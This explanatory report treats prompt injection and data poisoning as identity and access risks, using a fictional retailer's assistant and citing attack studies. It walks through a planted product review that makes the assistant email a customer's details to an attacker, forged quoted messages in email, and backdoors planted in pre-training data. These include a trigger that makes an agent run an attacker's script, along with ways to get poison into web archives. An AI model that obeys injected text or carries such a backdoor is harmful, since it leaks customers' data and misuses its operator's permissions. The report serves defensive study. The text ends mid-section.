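# Data poisoning and prompt injection as identity and access risks in AI models opened to outside users

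## What does an organisation expose when outsiders can reach its AI model?

Prompt injection and data poisoning let an outsider change what an AI system does without breaking into the computers that run it. In prompt injection, the outsider writes text that makes a model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. In data poisoning, the outsider plants or alters data that the system trains on, retrieves or remembers, so that its later behaviour changes. Both affect large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to text with text. How much harm either attack does depends largely on which permissions the system holds and who can write to the data it uses. Permissions and write access are matters for identity and access management (IAM), the systems and rules by which an organisation establishes who is making a request and decides what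 they may do.

A chatbot that only answers questions has few permissions that can be misused, but an agent, a model connected to tools that let it read or act on other systems, may have many. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In that count, a growing share of the tools take actions. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that the privileges an organisation gives its agents directly determine the risk those agents can introduce.

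### How a context comes together

For each response, software gives a model one body of text, called the context. The reply depends on that text and on what the model learned in training. The model has no standing connection to a customer, a database or earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the parts of a context.

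A fictional retailer with 400,000 customers has a website assistant that reads help pages, product reviews and orders, issues refunds of up to 50 pounds, and emails people a transcript of their chat. A customer, Priya, writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before the model produces any output, the retailer's software starts the context with developer instructions (to be polite, follow the returns policy and use the listed tools), then adds Priya's message and perhaps the help page on damaged goods.

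OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes this format as a list of messages, each with a role that names its source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for the output of a program. The application, not the model, sets each role. But developers can also use the user role for any data they want to supply, so the label doesn't prove that a person typed the message.

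The model cannot open the orders database either. It generates a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function with given values, in this case Priya's order number. The software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. For the kettle, the model might make one call to look up the order and another to refund 34 pounds, then write its reply.

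Adding the help page was an example of retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question is asked and putting them into the context. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some applications fetch the passages before the model starts. Others, as Anthropic describes, give the model only file paths, stored queries or links, and let it choose what to load through tools as it works. In these applications, the text the model has already read influences what it reads next.

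An agent with memory writes notes to a file outside the context, and software loads them into a later context. When a conversation grows too long, some systems also have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A sentence from an outsider can therefore persist after the original conversation ends.

OpenAI ranks all this material by authority. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages, while tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but training does not guarantee that they will, and in October 2025 the company acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document that sets out the ranking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), traces many weaknesses of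 these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

The model is trained before any of this, usually by another organisation. A developer first pre-trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it collected from public websites. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller, better material, such as model answers that people have written, and on people's judgements of which of several answers is best. An organisation that buys the model may fine-tune it again for its own purposes. NIST notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Fine-tuning data can also include text written by outsiders. If the invented retailer fine-tuned a model on old support chats, some of the training data would be sentences its customers wrote.

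### Direct and indirect exposure

Exposure is direct when outsiders can send the model messages, and indirect when they can write something that it later reads. A public chatbot is the clearest example of direct exposure. Anyone with a browser can send it messages, often without signing in, and can reword and retry them as often as the operator allows. Visitors cannot edit the developer's instructions, but their messages enter the same context as those instructions.

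An organisation exposes more when it offers a paid programming interface (API), through which customers' own software sends requests to the model. OpenAI's scheme lets developers using the API send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never produced. A developer can therefore write nearly the whole context and invent a history in which the model has already agreed to something. If the API also offers fine-tuning, the developer can change the model's parameters (the internal numbers set by training), though normally only in the developer's own copy.

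In return, the operator gets an account to bill and a key that identifies the account. The key is weak identification because it works for whoever holds it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot tell the intended program from a compromised one that presents the same key. The key also does not identify the people using the program. According to OpenAI, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer.

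The same difficulty arises between two companies when one deals with the other's agent. Suppose a travel agency's booking assistant asks an airline's assistant to change a seat. The airline may trust the agency's platform and still not know which traveller asked, or whether any traveller did. Surapani and colleagues list several unsettled questions across such boundaries, including who may vouch for an agent's role, how quickly partners learn that an earlier assurance no longer holds, and whose evidence assigns responsibility when something goes wrong. An early official document, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft proposal for a NIST project that concentrates on agents inside enterprises, where organisations have more control and visibility. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible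 later phases and excludes systems that only do retrieval.

An internal assistant with no public address can still read text written by outsiders. One that sorts a company's email reads whatever anybody sends to the company, and one that summarises web forms, support tickets or product reviews reads whatever people submit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious prompts into phishing emails so that an email-monitoring agent downloads malware. Surapani and colleagues treat an inbox both as something to protect, because the agent needs permission to read it, and as a source of hostile instructions. Firewalls and login pages control who can connect to the assistant, but the sender of an email never connects to it. To find this kind of exposure, an organisation has to list everyone who can write to anything the assistant reads.

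### The vocabulary of identity and access

The terms for describing who may do what are decades older than language models. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. At the retailer, Priya, the courier company and the program that sends invoices are all principals. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the principal the unit of accountability because a system grants permissions to principals and can later attribute actions to them.

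*Authentication* means establishing who or what is making a request, as when Priya signs in and the website confirms that the account is hers. A *credential* is something a principal presents as proof of identity or of a right to access, such as the password Priya signs in with. *Authorisation* means deciding whether that principal may do what it has asked to do, as when the website shows Priya her own order but refuses to show her a neighbour's. Saltzer and Schroeder separate permission to read from permission to write. The courier company, for example, may need permission to write a delivery note but not to read a customer's payment history.

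People often confuse authentication with authorisation, and this is harmful when agents are involved. A service may verify which agent sent a request without establishing whether the person behind it was entitled to make it. The model's decision to call a tool does not establish that entitlement either. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as a proposal that another part of the system must still approve or reject.

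Programs also need identities. A *service account* is an identity that belongs to a program and usually has standing permissions. The retailer's invoicing program uses one to read the day's orders at midnight, when no employee is signed in. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application that authenticates as a service account can reach everything the account can reach. This is tolerable for a conventional program, which performs the same few operations every night, but an agent chooses its operations as it runs, partly based on text it has just read.

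An *access token* is a digital credential that lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the specification behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, gives the standard example. A photo-sharing site issues a printing service a token for a user's protected photos, so the user never reveals her password to the printing service. Tokens grant narrower access than passwords, but that access is often still too broad for an agent. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may grant permission to send email without specifying the recipient, the subject or the task.

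*Least privilege* is the rule of granting only the permissions that a task needs, so that a program which answers questions about deliveries can read delivery dates but cannot issue refunds. The New Zealand government's standard, NCSC-NZ's *Least Privilege* (2025), applies the rule to applications and processes as well as to people, and ties it to functions approved in advance. Advance approval is difficult for agents, and Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable when it goes into service. That uncertainty does not justify every broad permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking.

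### What the retailer's assistant reads, and as whom it acts

The fictional retailer's assistant has five tools and three service accounts. Its developers write the instructions at the top of each context, and whoever opens the chat window writes the user messages. Everything else enters or leaves through the tools.

| Tool | What it returns or does | Who supplies the text or values | Identity it uses |
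|---|---|---|---|
| Help search | Returns passages from help pages | The retailer's web staff | Content account, which can read help pages and reviews |
| Review search | Returns product reviews | Anyone who registers as a customer | Content account |
| Order lookup | Returns one order | The buyer (address, gift message), the courier (delivery note) and the checkout software (everything else) | Orders account, which can read every customer's orders |
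| Refund | Pays back up to 50 pounds on an order | The model fills in the order number and the amount | Orders account, which can refund any order within that limit |
| Email transcript | Sends the chat from the retailer's support address | The model fills in the recipient; the chat supplies the text | Mail account, which can send to any address |

Reviews are an obvious way for outsiders to get text to the model. Orders also contain outsiders' text, because the buyer types the gift message and someone at the courier company types the delivery note. This is easier to miss because orders are stored in the retailer's own database and look like internal records. Only the help pages and developer instructions come entirely from the retailer's staff.

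None of the three accounts is Priya's. When the assistant looks up her kettle, the database receives a request from the orders account, which can open the orders of all 400,000 customers. It would receive the same request if a stranger in the chat asked about Priya's kettle. Unless other software checks that the order belongs to the person signed in, the privacy of those orders depends on how the model interprets the conversation. Security engineers call a program that is tricked into misusing its authority in this way a confused deputy. The refund limit applies to each call and doesn't cap the total, so it would allow a 50-pound refund for every customer, or 20 million pounds in all. The model also fills in the recipient when it sends a transcript.

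The retailer could have arranged this better, but its setup is plausible. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation grants it broad access at start-up and adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys, and checking permissions at each request instead of once at the start.

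When outside text takes effect matters as much as who wrote it. An outsider can influence the assistant's next response by getting text into its context, as Priya's message does in the chat she is in. An outsider can also plant or alter data that the system later trains on, or that it stores and later retrieves or remembers. For example, a review posted in March may have no effect until June, when a shopper asks about that kettle.

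## How can an outsider's text become an instruction the model follows?

A language model continues the text in its context, and any part of that text can change what comes next. The developer's instructions take effect this way, and a stranger's sentence can too. An outsider can target the retailer's assistant through direct injection, by typing instructions into the chat, or through indirect injection, by placing them in something the assistant reads while working for somebody else.

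### A chat message and a product review

Suppose a man called Colin opens the chat window to get a 50-pound refund that the retailer doesn't owe him. The software builds the context as it did for Priya. Colin writes that he works on the retailer's payments team and that the team has suspended the returns policy while it tests the refund tool. He then gives an order number and tells the assistant to refund 50 pounds on it.

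The context now holds a policy that rules out a refund for Colin and a later claim that the policy doesn't apply today. A well-trained model will probably give the policy more weight, since developer instructions outrank user messages. If the model generates the refund call anyway, the software runs it, because 50 pounds is within the limit. If the model refuses, Colin can change his story and try again.

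The indirect attack starts months earlier, in March, when someone registers as a customer and posts a review of the kettle. Most of the review is ordinary, but one passage is written to look like a note from the retailer's support staff. According to the note, the assistant must check the shopper's order for a safety recall before answering questions about this kettle, and must then email the transcript to the recall team, whose listed address belongs to the attacker.

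1. In June a shopper named Tom asks the assistant whether the kettle is noisy.
2. The model calls the review search. The software fetches several reviews, the planted one among them, and adds them to the context as a tool result.
3. The model follows the note and asks Tom for his order number, which he types in.
4. The model looks up the order and repeats Tom's name, address and purchases in the chat as it "checks" for a recall.
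5. The model calls the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient, and the transcript goes out.
6. The model answers Tom's question about the noise.

The attacker never opened the chat window, and the retailer's records show only permitted actions by Tom's session, the orders account and the mail account. The attack can also happen again whenever another shopper's question brings up the same review. Because the attacker planted the review in stored data, this is also data poisoning. Prompt injection and data poisoning overlap wherever a system retrieves text that outsiders wrote.

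Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, credits that work with demonstrating the attack on several deployed applications.

Indirect injection does not need an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent mistakes planted data for trusted data and acts on it. These attacks can make browser agents click where an attacker chooses, and can make coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run an attacker's code. At the retailer, a buyer might type a gift message formatted like another line in the order record, stating that the courier returned the parcel undelivered. The assistant would then apply the real returns policy as though that were true.

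### Injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though it can use the same tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September 2026 model, defines jailbreaks as prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. Jailbreaking targets a rule that the model's developer set for everyone, and it works even on a chatbot with no tools.

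Colin's refund breaks no such rule. The assistant is meant to refund customers, and the same tool call would be correct if it were made because of Priya's kettle. A model that refused every dangerous question could still pay him. In an indirect injection, the person using the assistant is a victim who has asked for nothing improper. OpenAI accordingly tests jailbreaks and injections separately, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

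### Commands and data in a single stream

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's words into its commands, for instance to find every customer with the surname the visitor typed. A visitor who types a surname, then the punctuation that ends it, then a command of their own can get the database to run that command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let someone copy or alter an entire database.

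Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. When a visitor searches for a customer by surname, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a surname to look for. If the visitor typed a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds nobody.

A language model does not process instructions separately from other text. Software turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. The labels that mark a passage as a developer's instruction or a tool's result are tokens in the same sequence. Training teaches the model to give these labels weight, but nothing in its architecture blocks commands in a passage labeled "tool".

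David C warned security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it. Engineers could remove the confusion between instructions and data at its root in SQL. He argued that language models have no built-in distinction between the two and that defences try to add one, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

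He preferred to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thought they could only reduce the risk from this one. He advised designers to assume an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call. For the retailer, that means assuming Colin can issue refunds and send email from the support address.

His argument shows that a guarantee is missing, but not how often attacks work. The evidence on their success rate has changed a good deal.

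### How often models comply

Reported attack success rates rarely measure the same thing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that studies use different agents, attacks and criteria for success. Early results were poor by any of these criteria. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which indirect injections succeeded 24 to 47% of the time against agents built on GPT-4.

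*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 more varied models. An attack succeeded if the model issued an unauthorised tool call or produced a secret string that served as proof of compromise. The tests ran in a sandbox that blocked any real transfer, so the rates measure attempts by the model. Whether an attempt would become a breach depends on what the surrounding software does with the call.

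The benchmark behind the sweep compares two ways of wording an attack. A crude injection simply demands the dangerous action. A task-aligned injection asks for the same action but presents it as a step needed to finish the user's task, as the recall note in the kettle review does. Separate runs on a few models compared the two directly:

| Model | Unauthorised attempts, crude wording | Unauthorised attempts, task-aligned wording |
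|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

Gemma would have looked immune in a test that used only the crude wording. The Spanish result was the opposite, and Mellafe Zuvic leaves open whether the model resisted the attacks or failed to format its calls properly. These runs also used only one author's attacks, delivered by one route in single-turn conversations.

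In the 27-model sweep, which reports the task-aligned wording, the mean attack success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini (a 2024 model) and GLM-4.5-Air made the unauthorised attempt in every trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did and GLM-5.2 did in 8.7% of trials, but other flagships had rates far above the flagship mean. The difference between the groups has no paired confidence intervals, so the threefold gap is better read as a warning about cheap models than as a precise ratio. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies with heavy traffic tend to choose cheap models. A shop with 400,000 customers would have a reason to, but Mellafe Zuvic gives no evidence of what any particular company runs.

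The newest flagship models do much better in their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. An automated attacker called GPT-Red supplied these tests, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so the results may somewhat overstate its resistance.

The security firm Gray Swan ran a harder outside test, drawing on 1,810 attacks from its public contests that covered coding, tool use and computer control. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference from OpenAI's internal failure rate of 0.21%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 3% of the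 time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger as well.

Anthropic's models show a similar improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. The attack sets may differ from those OpenAI used, so these results can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, calls that model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

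None of the attacks in the 129 scenarios succeeded, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will meet, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%, and real attackers do not choose their attacks at random. In results from the previous winter, success rates varied widely with the number of attempts and the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks against that model worked 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but that when it operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts gave the attacker a 57.1% chance of success even with safeguards.

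An operator can limit how often Colin retries. Limiting attempts through the review is harder, because every shopper who asks about the kettle triggers another one. If 2,000 shoppers ask, a 0.21% failure rate means about four leaked transcripts.

### The argument that agents will always be vulnerable

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might not be safe. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) starts with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The problem is that the approval may be false, not that the email contains an instruction. An assistant that disregards all such statements will also disregard the true ones.

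Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. In their account, an injection supplies a false answer to one of them. Colin lies about who is asking, and the recall note contains a made-up authority for sending the transcript.

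Their formal argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as who made the request and who approved it.
2. When the agent decides, it has only its observations. It has verified some of them and cannot verify the rest.
3. For some action, two situations give the agent exactly the same observations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other it is not, and an attacker has produced the same text without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
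4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both situations.

The agent then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates sum to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. Suppose customers write to the retailer that someone in the shop promised them a refund, and the retailer keeps no record of such promises. The true and false claims are worded identically, so an assistant that pays 90% of them pays 90% of the false ones and turns away 10% of the honest customers. A more intelligent assistant couldn't tell the claims apart either.

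All of this concerns only *some* action, so to justify the "always" in their title, the researchers add the informal premise that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only part of it. They also argue that an attacker who cannot fake the facts can still influence the agent's judgement, for example by writing that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting at once.

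In their experiments, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for summaries. The attacker revised each email based on the assistant's response, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. The assistant eventually sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. The same emails also worked, without further changes, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

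The 96.7% figure shouldn't be compared directly with Gray Swan's 8.5%. Sending an unwanted reply is much less harmful than stealing or destroying data. The attacker could also read the assistant's instructions, which told it to act without asking the user first whenever an action seemed appropriate. Still, the forged quotations worked on models that had flagged plainer attempts as injections.

In another test, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant had permission to handle with a request to send something outside the organisation, which it did not have permission to do. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero.

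Newer models may still have this weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, although robust on the injection benchmark, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Resisting injected instructions and doubting plausible but unverified claims seem to be partly separate abilities.

The best reply to the argument is in the researchers' own appendix. The theorem applies only where two situations look identical to the agent, and it doesn't prove that every deployment contains such a pair. If a trusted check can tell the two situations apart, the theorem no longer covers that case. For example, if the retailer's staff recorded refund promises on the order, software could check for that record to tell a false claim from a true one. An assistant can also ask its user whether she wrote a message quoted in her name, though every such question takes away some of the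 autonomy that people want from an agent.

The theorem also applies to people, since a human clerk with the same email and records would face the same two errors. It supports only the claim that an agent will make mistakes wherever its action depends on a statement it has no means of checking, which is narrower than the paper's title. How much of an agent's work depends on such statements varies by job. Software can easily check the recipient of Tom's transcript by comparing the address with the one on his account. The agent has no such check for Priya's statement that her kettle arrived cracked, so the retailer will sometimes pay up to 50 pounds for a kettle that arrived undamaged.

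## How can data planted earlier change what the system does later?

An outsider can plant data in four places: the text a developer pre-trains a model on, the examples and ratings later used to fine-tune it, a retrieval collection, and the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, whereas text planted in a retrieval collection or an agent's notes enters a later context without changing them. The kettle review was part of a retrieval collection, and its recall note was in the retailer's database for three months before it did any harm.

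| Place | Who can write there | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish on a website that the developer's software copies | When the developer releases a model trained on it | As long as anyone uses that model or one built from it | Users of every application that runs on the model |
| Fine-tuning data and feedback | Contractors, data suppliers, and customers whose chats or ratings the organisation reuses | After the next round of fine-tuning | Usually until the organisation retrains from a clean version | Users of that organisation's model |
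| Retrieval collection | Staff, suppliers, and anyone who can submit a review, ticket or document | As soon as the software indexes the text | Until someone deletes it | Anyone whose question brings it up |
| Agent memory | The agent's users, and whoever wrote the things it reads | In a later session | Until someone deletes the note and any copies | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |

### Backdoors and triggers

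*Development-time threats*, a guide from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, defines sabotage as poisoning that spoils a model's responses to ordinary inputs. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. OWASP's example is a fraud detector that has learned to ignore any transaction for one particular amount.

A trigger can be anything in the input that the attacker can supply or predict, such as an odd phrase or a file path. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each example a little better. If the same behaviour always follows an odd phrase in the training data, the model learns to connect the two. Ordinary text never contains the phrase, so training on it does little to undo the connection.

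Testers have a good chance of noticing sabotage, because it affects everyday questions. They can easily miss a backdoor, because they don't know which input triggers it and nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code.

### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its pre-training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens, so the largest models seemed fairly safe.

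In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered in their tests (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

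Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic says the team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it clearly straight after pre-training. Many dangerous behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

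The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the tokens in a text. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough for a reader to notice. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced an increase of over 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

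*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on the mathematics of a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength α that an attacker needs depends on π, the poisoned share of the training data. For a neuron that cannot learn new features, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2). For one that can learn to detect the trigger, α grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the first neuron needs a trigger 100 times as strong, while the second needs one only 10 times as strong. Clean data still dilutes the poison in this model, but much less than one might expect.

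Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they resumed pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They also did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

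### Larger ambitions, smaller models

No published follow-up appears to have tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters, but one has tested a much more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

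One trigger tested was an odd string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything.

With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the odd string. A prompt counted towards these figures if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable, as the smallest model produced the command for 13.1% of prompts with the file path and the middle one for 51.9%.

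The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a fake note about a software update. In the largest model, the prose version produced the 92.7% result, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. A filter for text resembling chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective prose documents.

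These results do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. The 0.1% dose amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the odd string, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time in the only model they trained that way. The gibberish study produced a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, although the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' test also had to survive fine-tuning. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour they want to plant. However, success rose steadily with model size, without levelling off, so tests on small models may understate the risk to large ones.

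### Getting text into the pre-training data

In both experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that the developer's software copied it and did not filter it out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for comments posted under web pages.

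They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a randomly chosen page has comments and that a comment planted there would survive extraction and filtering.

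At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts, provided the archive then copied those pages. The estimate doesn't account for spam protection, because the team posted nothing on real websites. It also relies on one openly published set of filters, and leading companies may filter differently.

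Attackers can also poison a dataset by buying expired web domains. Some datasets consist of links instead of files, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an older estimate that it would cost about $60 to control 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images.

Getting text into the training data does not guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also planted brand preferences, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

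Fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models, whereas the agent backdoor was stronger in larger models. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain this difference. One possible reason is that fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can change a general preference, but no examples of a secret trigger.

### Fine-tuning data and user feedback

Far fewer people can write fine-tuning data. They include contractors who write example answers, companies that sell datasets, and customers whose conversations an organisation uses for training. Users also contribute when they rate answers. Developers often train a second model on these ratings to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors by poisoning such ratings.

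In their fine-tuning experiments, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples each, and counts a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common only from about 1,000 examples.

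Clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few of them, the model misbehaved all the time and was easy to catch.

If the fictional retailer fine-tuned a model on old support chats, its customers would control only their own side of each conversation, and the model would learn mainly to imitate the employees' replies. To plant a behaviour, an attacker would have to get employees to write the desired replies, perhaps hundreds of times. Ratings would give an outsider more direct influence, since someone with many customer accounts could repeatedly approve the same kind of bad answer.

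### The retrieval collection

An attacker who poisons a retrieval collection does not have to wait for a model to train on it. Retrieval software typically converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question, then adds to the model's context the few texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

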